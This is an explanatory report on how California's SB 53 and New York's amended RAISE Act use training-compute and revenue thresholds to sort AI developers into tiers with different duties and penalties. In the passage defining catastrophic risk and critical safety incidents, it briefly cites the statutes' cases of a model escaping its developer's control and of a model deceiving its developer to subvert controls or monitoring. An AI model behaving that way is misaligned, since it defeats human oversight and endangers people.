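# Revenue and compute-spending triggers in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

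## What the two laws ask of smaller and larger frontier developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act regulate the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models. Both require developers to publish information about those models and report serious safety incidents to the state. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's legislature rewrote its act before the original version applied to anyone, and much of the new text copies California's word for word.

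Both laws classify developers by training computation and revenue. A person who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than a set amount of computation is a frontier developer and has a few duties. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer, and has more duties, if it and its affiliates (companies that control it, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it) together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register with New York as large developers.

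### Training compute and the 10^26 line

Training a model means adjusting its numerical parameters, of which the largest models have hundreds of billions or more, until its outputs fit the training data. Each adjustment takes a great many additions and multiplications. The total number of these operations over the whole of training is the model's training compute, and the usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. A common rule of thumb for language models estimates the total from the number of parameters (N) and the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data (D):

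training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

By that formula, training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the 10^26 threshold in both laws. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each continuously performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach that threshold in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A system built only to forecast the weather would presumably not qualify, however much compute was used to train it.

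Compute used after the original training run for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications counts toward the same total. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations in its original run and another 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the threshold. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run for which it intends to use that much compute, even if it doesn't finish the run.

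The wording is less clear about a firm that modifies somebody else's model. The model's compute total includes the original training run, but the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". The more natural reading is that a firm that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it with little compute has not used 10^26 operations itself and is not covered. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, makes the narrower claim that the New York act does not cover companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models. A November 2026 compliance guide in the National Law Review advises firms that fine-tune or materially modify models to examine their position more closely.

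Training compute is measured for each model, regardless of the developer's size, and a developer can usually work it out in advance because it has to plan and pay for the chips. Revenue changes from year to year, so a developer can enter or leave the upper tier without changing its model. Both laws apply the size test only to developers that meet the model test. A bank with $50 billion in revenue that has trained nothing above 10^26 operations has no obligations under either act, while a company with no revenue that has trained one such model is a frontier developer.

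### How the two-tier structure came about

The direct predecessor of both laws is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The cost threshold applied to the training of a particular model, and the test did not consider the developer's revenue. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a working group on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025.

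Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to put that report's recommendations into law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, called it "much narrower than its predecessor". According to the analysis, amendments made to meet opponents' concerns had removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and coverage of foundation models below the compute threshold. The amendments also limited the safety framework to large frontier developers and gave developers with revenue under $500 million a less demanding transparency report. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

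New York adopted the same structure only after amending its law. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. As passed, the act covered a single class of company, the large developer, defined as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on training compute. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, written before the final text appeared, reported that Hochul and the legislature had agreed on changes, including a $500 million revenue test to match California's. The amending act, signed on 27 March 2026, repealed and replaced the whole article.

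The amendment mostly weakened the law for the biggest companies but extended it to smaller developers. The original text required a developer to test a model before release for an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm (at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage). The new text instead requires a large developer to publish a document describing its own assessments and precautions, and then to follow it. The original text placed no obligations on developers below its spending threshold, but the new text places some on anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, except for some academic institutions.

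### The duties in each tier

How much the duties require depends on two definitions that are nearly identical in the two acts. One is catastrophic risk, a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's work will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

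A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its own developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

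A developer must report the deceptive model even if nobody has come to harm.

The table follows the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the text of the amended RAISE Act in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| Who owes it | Duty | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | Transparency report, on or before release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Developer's website, a way to contact it, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, general restrictions on use | Same |
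| Every frontier developer | Report of a critical safety incident | To the Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery | To an office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| Every frontier developer | Warning of imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | To a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours | Same |
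| Every frontier developer | Truthful statements | No materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it | Same |
| Every frontier developer | Whistleblower rules | No contract or policy that silences safety staff, no retaliation, and notice to those staff of their rights | None in the act |
| Large frontier developers only | Safety framework | Publish it, follow it, review it yearly, and publish material changes with reasons within 30 days | Same, with a description "in detail" |
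| Large frontier developers only | Risk-assessment summaries in the transparency report | Assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the part played by outside evaluators, other steps under the framework | Same |
| Large frontier developers only | Reports on internal use | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Same interval, or another reasonable schedule that the state office agrees to |
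| Large frontier developers only | Truthful statements about the framework | No materially false or misleading statement about carrying it out | Same |
| Large frontier developers only | Anonymous internal channel for safety staff | Required, with monthly updates to the person who raised the concern | None in the act |
| Large frontier developers only | Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
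| Large frontier developers only | Fees | None | Pro rata share of the cost of administering the act |

In the short transparency report, a smaller developer has to state which languages its model supports and what the model is for, but doesn't have to cover the model's dangers. Only a large developer has to report whether anyone has checked if its model can help build a weapon. Developers in either tier may include the report in a larger document, such as the system card or model card that companies commonly publish as a technical description of a new model, so many of them will have little extra work.

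The state offices that receive incident reports may share them with other parts of government. In California, these include the Legislature, the Governor and federal authorities. Both acts exempt the reports from public-records requests, so the public sees only anonymized totals in annual reports, which begin in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Both states may accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of their own, but New York would still require copies.

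Registration is the largest addition New York made to the Californian model. The act bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the costs. The statement gives the company's names and addresses and three points of contact. A privately or closely held company must also list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or did so in the preceding five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. The developer must file a new statement early if ownership of the model changes or the reported facts change materially.

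All this goes to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. The National Law Review guide reports that the department wants the internal-use summaries within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter.

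The fees are hard to estimate. The act provides for "pro rata shares" of the direct and indirect costs of administering it, but doesn't fix a sum or define what the shares are proportional to, and few companies are likely to share the costs. DIGIT must publish a list of the large developers that have filed. There will be no such list of smaller frontier developers, so the state will have to learn of them from their websites, the press or incident reports.

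### Who can be fined

Section 22757.15 of California's Business and Professions Code penalizes a "large frontier developer" that fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a false or misleading statement that the act prohibits, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. The penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. The cap was $10 million before the September 2025 amendments, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

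Section 22757.15 does not mention frontier developers below the revenue line, though they share some of the duties behind the four failures it penalizes. They must meet all of the incident-reporting duties and some of the duties on published documents and truthful statements. A company with $400 million in revenue must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, just as a company with $40 billion must, but the section sets no fine if the smaller company fails to report.

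New York's law has the same gap. Section 1427 of the General Business Law lists the same four failures and again names only large frontier developers (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, 2026). The Attorney General may seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and the act gives private parties no right to sue. The RAISE Act as passed had capped the penalty for a first violation at $10 million. For a company just over the $500 million threshold, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Neither act defines what counts as a single violation, so total penalties could be much larger if a court treated, for example, each missing document as a separate violation.

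New York has a separate penalty for registration failures. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT may charge a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file its disclosure statement or leaves false information uncorrected, or $365,000 over a full year, plus any assessments it owes. The provision applies to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines. Since only large frontier developers have to file a statement, it is hard to see how a smaller one could owe the daily penalty. A missing statement might also count as a failure to transmit a required document, which would trigger the $1 million penalty too. The Paypers reported in November that a state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement against unregistered companies would work. On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit to pursue violations of the act.

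The real legal threat to a smaller developer under SB 53 comes from the whistleblower rules. They are in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of California's Labor Code, separate from the law's other rules, and have their own remedies. Most of them apply to every frontier developer. They protect "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The September 2025 amendments removed protection for contractors. A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask the court for an injunction while the case is pending, and recover attorney's fees if they win. Once the employee shows that the protected disclosure more likely than not contributed to, for example, a dismissal, the developer must meet a higher standard and prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons.

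These protections cover employees who report that the company has violated SB 53's transparency chapter. So if a smaller developer conceals a critical safety incident, the state cannot fine it under section 22757.15, but the developer still cannot lawfully punish a safety engineer for telling the Attorney General. The amended RAISE Act has no equivalent, so employees in New York have only the protections in the state's general labor law.

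### A smaller developer's position in practice

Suppose a startup with $50 million in revenue has just trained a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations and wants to sell it in both states. When it releases the model, it must publish one web page or model card with the basic facts. It does not have to write a framework, summarize risk assessments, register, or pay fees. It must not make misleading claims about catastrophic risk, and it needs someone who can recognize a critical safety incident and report it to New York within 72 hours. In California, it must also notify its safety staff of their rights, either by posting a notice in the workplace or in writing once a year.

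If the startup keeps the model to itself, it doesn't even have to publish a transparency report on its website. That report is due only on deployment, which both acts define as making the model available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. Only large developers must file the internal-use summaries through which the state would learn about an unreleased model. A smaller company could therefore run a frontier model internally for months without having to file any report about it with the state, provided no critical safety incident occurred.

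Some press accounts leave out the lower tier entirely. The Paypers, for instance, describes the RAISE Act as applying to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This is wrong, because the act requires incident reporting and a basic transparency report from every frontier developer, but it roughly describes which companies New York can fine under the act.

The smaller developer's duties are still legally binding, and other statutes may provide some way to enforce them. Both acts preserve duties and remedies that exist elsewhere, and both states have general laws that let their attorneys general act against unlawful business conduct. It is an open question whether a court would let a state use such a law to penalize a company that the legislature left out of the penalty section, and the company would have a decent argument that the omission was deliberate. Investors and large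 customers may apply more pressure than the state does, since their contracts commonly require a company to confirm that it complies with applicable law. A startup that has ignored its reporting duties could not truthfully confirm this.

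## SB 53's test of $500 million in annual revenue

Under the Business and Professions Code, a frontier developer is in SB 53's upper tier if it and its affiliates together had "annual gross revenues" above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Earlier drafts put the figure at $100 million.

SB 53 leaves several terms in its revenue test undefined. Their meaning doesn't affect whether Google or Meta meets the test, but it matters for a developer with a few hundred million dollars in revenue or a small lab with a large owner. The California Department of Technology, which must review the act's definitions every year, repeats the test's wording on its website without explaining it. Latham & Watkins' client alert *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) also repeats it without explanation. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which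 developers the bill covered, but according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the September 2025 amendments replaced that power with advisory reports from the department. A dispute over the wording would therefore probably end up in court.

### What counts as revenue

Gross revenue is what a company earns from its customers before it subtracts costs, so a developer can lose billions and still count as large. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives Anthropic's 2025 revenue as $4,585 million and its net loss as $41,965 million. The test uses only the revenue figure. It also excludes money from investors and lenders, and so nearly all of the $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held at the end of June 2026.

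Whether interest on that kind of money counts as revenue is a harder question. A software company's accounts normally show interest separately from revenue, but some tax rules include it in gross receipts. At 4% a year, $13 billion in the bank earns $520 million, so a developer with no customers could exceed the $500 million threshold if interest counts. The ordinary accounting meaning of "revenues" suggests that it doesn't.

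SB 53 doesn't specify an accounting standard for measuring revenue. If a customer pays $120 million in December for a year's access to a model, a company that keeps its books on a cash basis records all $120 million that year. A company that follows standard US accounting rules records about $10 million in December and the rest over the following eleven months. A large company with audited accounts has little choice of method, but a young private company may have some.

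Sales through another company raise a similar problem. Amazon's cloud business sells Anthropic's Claude models to its own customers through a service called Bedrock (Fortune, 2026). Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a developer's model, and the cloud company keeps $30. If the developer is the seller (the "principal", in accounting terms) and the cloud company is only its agent, the developer books $100 in revenue and $30 in costs. If the cloud company is the seller, the developer books $70 in revenue. With $600 million of such sales, the developer's revenue would be either $600 million or $420 million. Futurum Group, an analyst firm, expected US securities regulators to look closely at this classification in Anthropic's accounts (*Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*). The classification doesn't affect whether Anthropic meets SB 53's revenue test,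 but it could for a smaller developer. The state could cite the word "gross" to argue for the higher number, though an accountant could answer that $70 is the developer's gross revenue if the cloud company was its customer.

The sentence also has no geographic limit. The natural reading is that worldwide revenue counts, since the legislature could have written "in California" and didn't. This reading fits the act's purpose, because the act directs the Department of Technology to keep the definition aimed at "well-resourced frontier developers", and a company's resources don't depend on where its customers live. Courts must also construe the act liberally to carry out its purposes. The revenue test in California's consumer privacy law has a much lower threshold but uses almost the same words, also without a geographic limit.

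### The lag between growth and coverage

A developer with revenue of exactly $500 million does not count as large, because the test requires revenue "in excess of" that amount. The test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company whose financial year ends in June has to recombine its figures. A fast-growing company can also pass $500 million long before it counts as large.

AI companies often announce a run rate, which is current revenue scaled up to a full year. A company with $50 million in revenue in its latest month has a run rate of $600 million, whatever it earned in the months before. The statute looks at the revenue the company actually earned over the year. If the run rate rises by equal steps from R₀ at the start of the year to R₁ at the end, that revenue is the average of the two:

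revenue for the year = (R₀ + R₁) / 2

A company whose run rate rises evenly from $100 million in January to $900 million in December earns $500 million in revenue that year. This does not exceed the threshold, so the company stays in the lower tier for all of the next year. If it keeps growing at the same pace, its run rate will reach $1.7 billion by the end of the second year. It will become a large frontier developer the next day, 18 months after its run rate passed $500 million.

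Growth by a steady percentage, which is closer to how a successful startup grows, lengthens the delay because more of the year's revenue comes in the last few months. The formula is then:

revenue for the year = (R₁ − R₀) / ln(R₁ / R₀)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With the same start and end points, the company books only about $364 million. A company growing ninefold in a year could finish it with a run rate of more than $1.2 billion and still be under the line.

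Anthropic's revenue figures show how much the delay can matter. The table applies the test to the revenue Financial Express took from the company's filing, excluding any affiliate revenue.

| Period | Revenue booked | Effect under the test |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | Below the line for 2024 |
| 2024 | $386 million | Below the line for 2025 |
| 2025 | $4,585 million | Above the line for 2026 |
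| First half of 2026 | $16,286 million | Already above the line for 2027 |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so Anthropic was above the $500 million threshold from the first day. Had the act started a year earlier, Anthropic's 2024 revenue of $386 million would have kept it in the lower tier for all of 2025, with no duty to publish a safety framework. It was already one of the best-known frontier developers in the world, and its revenue in the first half of 2025 was $1,163 million, an annualized rate of about $2.3 billion. Under the $100 million threshold in the earlier drafts, it would have been in the upper tier.

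The gap between run rate and booked revenue was even wider in 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* puts Anthropic's revenue for April to June at $11.6 billion, a run rate of about $46 billion. Anthropic's status that summer still depended on its 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion.

A company close to the $500 million threshold may become a large developer before it knows that it has. Its status changes on 1 January, but it won't finish its accounts for the old year until weeks or months later. SB 53 gives it no grace period to write a framework. In New York, large developers must register by 1 January 2027, the day after the year that counts ends, so a developer expecting about $500 million in revenue for 2026 has to decide whether to register based on an estimate. Latham & Watkins advises companies approaching the thresholds to build their compliance systems well in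 advance.

### Whose revenue counts

Whether a company is an affiliate depends on control, either direct or through intermediaries, but the act doesn't define "control". Its definition of an affiliate closely follows federal securities rules, which define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, through voting shares, by contract or otherwise. A court would probably start with that definition, which allows an owner to have control with less than half of the shares and doesn't automatically give control to a large investor.

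#### A lab with a large minority investor

Amazon's investment in Anthropic is a good test of the rule. According to Fortune, a company filing from April 2026 valued Amazon's stake at about $74 billion, roughly a fifth of investors' valuation of Anthropic at the time. The stake consisted of $42.2 billion in notes that Amazon can convert into shares and $32 billion in nonvoting preferred stock.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, its strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting stock, and an independent trust can elect a majority of the board. After the share sale, a company owned by the seven co-founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. These arrangements leave Amazon without the power to direct Anthropic's management.

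The state could argue that Amazon controls Anthropic by contract. Fortune reports that Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years, and Amazon also resells Anthropic's models. That much business gives Amazon influence, but a supply contract doesn't normally let the supplier run its customer. Amazon is therefore probably not an affiliate, so its revenue wouldn't count. The question no longer matters for Anthropic, whose own revenue is enough to meet the test, but it would decide the tier of a lab the size Anthropic was in 2024.

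#### xAI, X and SpaceX

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, when he already controlled the social network X and the rocket and satellite company SpaceX. xAI bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026.

Before these deals, xAI had no corporate parent, and its own sales were small. But affiliates include companies under common control, and the controlling "person" can presumably be a human being, since the act says "natural person" elsewhere when it means only humans. If Musk controlled both companies, X's revenue, which was in the billions, would have counted toward xAI's total even before the purchase. The mergers probably didn't change the result, but they made the affiliation easier to prove. Since February 2026, SpaceX's ownership of xAI has been enough to establish it, without examining Musk's shareholdings. Whether Tesla is also an affiliate is less clear, because Musk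 runs it with a minority of its shares, but xAI's total would exceed $500 million without Tesla's revenue.

#### DeepSeek and its fund

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek and co-founded High-Flyer, controls both, so High-Flyer's revenue counts toward DeepSeek's under SB 53's test.

It isn't obvious what counts as a fund manager's revenue. A hypothetical manager with $10 billion of clients' money might charge 1% of assets and 20% of profits. In a year when the investments gain 25%, it earns $600 million ($100 million from assets and $500 million from profits), which puts an affiliated AI lab over the $500 million threshold. In a year when they gain 5%, it earns $200 million, and the lab may be under the threshold. A lab's tier could therefore depend on the stock market. The result would change again if the funds themselves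 were affiliates and their trading gains counted as revenue.

The revenue test matters for DeepSeek only if the company is a frontier developer. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or a thirtieth of the threshold. Later models may have used more.

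#### A retailer that trains one model

A supermarket chain with $100 billion in sales would enter the upper tier as soon as it trained one general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Its grocery sales would meet the revenue test even if the model had earned nothing.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the working group report behind SB 53, warned that company-level thresholds may bring in big firms from other industries that are "simply exploring the use of AI", because such thresholds may not separate a firm's AI work from the rest of its business. It also warned that they could miss small companies with influential models, and gave DeepSeek as an example.

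The first warning applies less to SB 53 than to a size test alone, because SB 53 applies its compute test first, and a retailer that has paid for a training run of 10^26 operations is doing more than exploring. Still, a specialist lab with $400 million in revenue could release an identical model and owe only the short transparency report. The difference makes sense as a way to put the heavier duties on companies that can afford them, since grocery revenue can pay for lawyers and safety staff, but it makes less sense as a measure of danger.

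#### Adding up the group

The statute adds affiliates' revenues "collectively" but doesn't specify how to treat sales between them. Suppose a lab earns $300 million, all from its parent company, and the parent earns $250 million from outside customers. Adding the two figures gives $550 million, while consolidated accounts, which treat the group as one business and remove internal sales, give $250 million. The consolidated figure is more sensible because the group received only $250 million from outside. But a person like Musk can control several companies that publish no joint accounts, so someone would have to calculate the total specifically for this test.

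When a lab buys a company partway through a year, the result of the revenue test can depend on whether the company's revenue from before the purchase counts. For example, a lab with $150 million in 2026 revenue might buy a company halfway through the year that has $500 million in revenue spread evenly over 2026. Consolidated accounts include the new subsidiary only from the date of purchase, so the group would report $400 million. SB 53 counts the revenue that the developer "together with its affiliates" had in the preceding year, which more naturally means the full 2026 revenue of every company that is an affiliate now, or $650 million. On the same reading, a small lab that sells itself to a large company in March becomes a large frontier developer on the day the sale closes.

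### Leaving the upper tier

A developer can drop out of the upper tier if its revenue falls. A company with $700 million in revenue in 2027 and $450 million in 2028 counts as large throughout 2028 and stops counting as large on 1 January 2029. From then on, it no longer has to maintain or follow a safety framework or send summaries of its internal risk assessments to the state. The Attorney General could presumably still sue over violations from the years when the company was large.

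A company can't leave the lower tier in the same way. A frontier developer is someone who "has trained" a frontier model, and no later event changes that. The law firm Nelson Mullins reads the act as continuing to apply to a developer's qualifying model even if the developer later uses less compute. The company would still have to report incidents involving its model and, for five years, keep the full text of anything it had redacted from its published documents.

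A parent company might try to get its AI business out of the upper tier by spinning it off. Their revenue would still be combined if the parent kept control of the new company, or if one shareholder controlled both. If the parent distributed the new company's shares to thousands of small investors, neither company would control the other and they would stop being affiliates. The new company would then count only its own revenue, either immediately or from the following January, depending on whether "affiliates" means current affiliates or those from the preceding year.

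The effect of a spin-off also depends on which company trained the model. If the lab was already a separate subsidiary and trained the model itself, it remains a frontier developer. If the parent trained the model and then transferred it to a new company, a literal reading of the act would leave the duties with the parent, which no longer has the model. The new company would have none until it trained a frontier model of its own. A court might well reject that reading, especially if the parent had no reason for the transfer other than avoiding the duties, and the act's liberal-construction clause would support the court in doing so.

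A simpler way for a lab to stay under the $500 million threshold is to sell through an independent distributor. If a lab licenses its model to an unrelated company that sells $2 billion of services and pays the lab $400 million, the lab is below the threshold. But the lab would have to give up control of its sales business, which few would do just to avoid writing a safety framework.

### What outsiders can check

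When a developer or its parent is listed on a stock exchange, anyone can read its audited revenue. For a private company, outsiders mostly have to rely on press reports and the company's own announcements, which often give run rates. A company that announces a $600 million run rate in December may have booked nearly $600 million that year if its sales were flat, or $300 million if they rose evenly from nothing, so the announcement doesn't show whether its revenue passed $500 million.

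Anthropic was in this position until 26 October 2026, when its share-sale filing made its full finances public for the first time (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). By then SB 53 had been in force for almost ten months. The filing also disclosed the voting arrangements that an outsider needs to apply the affiliate rule. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times.

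SB 53 does not require developers to tell California their revenue, list their affiliates or declare which tier they are in. The act's ban on misleading statements covers catastrophic risk and the safety framework, so a false claim about revenue would not violate it. A company that wrongly decides it is small violates the act by failing to publish a framework, but from outside it looks the same as a small company that doesn't have to publish one. The Attorney General can demand financial accounts in an investigation, but first needs some reason to suspect the company.

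Bommasani and colleagues had also warned of this danger. They wrote that when a company alone decides whether a law applies to it, the law may fail through "widespread null compliance". They cited a study by Wright and colleagues of a New York City law that requires bias audits of hiring software. Only 18 of the 391 employers studied had posted an audit, and the researchers couldn't tell who was breaking the law because employers had so much discretion over whether it covered them.

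Revenue is easier to check than many other facts about an AI company, including training compute, which few developers publish. Investors and tax authorities see revenue figures, and a company growing toward $500 million usually wants people to know. The ownership details that New York collects at registration will help identify affiliates, but the state won't have them for a company that wrongly thinks it needn't register.

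### Which companies appear to be covered

California publishes no list of large frontier developers. The evidence on the revenue test is strong for every major American developer, but the evidence on the compute test is mostly indirect.

Indirect evidence makes it very likely that Anthropic has trained a model above SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times. On chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 28 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $83 million at an assumed $3 an hour. Anthropic spent more than 100 times that amount, though much of it went to running models for customers. Anthropic also published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, which the act requires only of large frontier developers.

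The Assembly committee's analysis named OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of frontier models. The list is weak evidence that SB 53 covers these models, because the committee was using the term loosely. For example, DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which was trained with far less compute than the bill's threshold.

| Developer | Evidence on revenue | Evidence on compute | Large frontier developer? |
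|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $4,585 million in 2025, from its filing | No published total; scale of spending; its own SB 53 framework | Yes |
| OpenAI | About $13 billion in 2025, according to press reports | No published total; Infobae lists it among companies that must register in New York | Yes |
| xAI | Billions of dollars at X and SpaceX | The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 used several times 10^26 operations | Yes |
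| Google | Parent company Alphabet reports hundreds of billions of dollars a year | No published total; among the largest owners of AI chips | Almost certainly |
| Meta | More than $100 billion a year | No published total for its newest models | Probably |
| Amazon and Microsoft | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year each | Both train their own models, but have published no totals | Unclear |
| DeepSeek | Private, and depends partly on fund fees | About 3.3 × 10^24 operations for V3 | Not on its published figures |

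New York's list of registered large developers should settle some of these cases. The two states' definitions match, so a company on that list will struggle to claim it belongs in California's lower tier.

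## The RAISE Act's test of total spending on training compute

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed on 12 June 2025 measured a developer's size by its spending on computation for its largest models, not by its revenue. A company could therefore come under the act before it had sold anything. Governor Hochul signed that version in December, after she and the legislature had agreed to replace it.

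The definitions are in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the final version of the bill. Under that text, a frontier model was either of the following:

- a full-scale model, trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million;
- a distilled model, made by applying knowledge distillation to a full-scale model, at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

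A large developer was a person that had trained at least one frontier model, either "full-scale" or "distilled" (this report's labels), and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. Colleges and universities were exempt for academic research.

Summaries of the bill often get these conditions wrong. A full-scale model had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, but an automated summary on BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, says that meeting either condition was enough. The law firm Cooley's alert *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes a large developer as one that spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million overall, which was the rule in earlier drafts.

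The act as passed also had no requirement that a model be general-purpose, so it could have covered a weather-forecasting system.

### How the act measured compute cost

The act defined compute cost as the cost of the compute used in a model's "final training run", calculated at the average published market price of cloud compute in the United States when training began. The developer made the calculation, which had to be reasonable.

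The result could be far from what the company paid. Suppose a developer uses 40 million chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) in its final run and another 30 million on experiments and failed attempts. The average published price is $3 an hour, but the developer has negotiated a rate of $2. It has paid $140 million in total, including $80 million for the final run. Its compute cost under the act is 40 million × $3, or $120 million, so the model meets the cost threshold.

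A developer that owned its chips would have made the same calculation, even though it paid no rent. Without that rule, a company like Google, which designs its own chips and runs them in its own data centers, could have reported a much lower cost than a startup that rented the same computing power. The rule also prevented a cloud company from bringing an affiliated lab below the threshold by charging it very little for compute. Salaries, training data, and the cost of running the finished model for customers didn't count.

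The words "final training run" leave some doubt about how to treat models trained in stages. A developer might use 35 million chip-hours to train a model on text and then 15 million on reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and is adjusted according to how well it does. At $2.50 an hour, the text stage costs $87.5 million and the reinforcement learning $37.5 million. Only their total, $125 million, exceeds the cost threshold. The legislature probably meant to count the total, since otherwise a developer could avoid the act by adding a short final stage to every model. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act avoid the problem by counting all the stages together.

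The choice of price could matter even more. Cloud companies publish several prices for the same chip, and an hour bought on demand usually costs more than an hour reserved a year ahead. The act didn't explain which of these prices to average, or whether to average across different kinds of chip. A developer using a chip that no American cloud company rents out would have had to estimate a price from similar chips.

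### The cost of 10^26 operations

A full-scale model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million. Which of the two decided the matter depended on the price of computation:

cost of the run = operations ÷ (useful operations per second × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Useful operations per second means the chip's maximum speed multiplied by its utilization, the share of that speed a real training run achieves. Nvidia's H100, which many AI companies have used for training, has a maximum of about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At 40% utilization, it performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million at $2 an hour.

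Newer chips are faster, so the same run can cost less than $100 million even at a higher hourly price. The prices in the table are illustrative assumptions.

| Useful operations per second | Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^14 | $2.00 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| 4 × 10^14 | $1.40 | $97 million | 1.03 × 10^26 |
| 10^15 | $4.00 | $111 million | 9 × 10^25 |
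| 10^15 | $3.00 | $83 million | 1.2 × 10^26 |

The thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million coincide when a dollar buys 10^18 operations. If computation is more expensive than that, every model above 10^26 operations also costs more than $100 million, so the cost test excludes no one. If it is cheaper, a model can exceed 10^26 operations and still fall outside the act. At the price in the table's last row, a developer could train a model with 1.15 × 10^26 operations for about $96 million and have no obligations under the act as passed.

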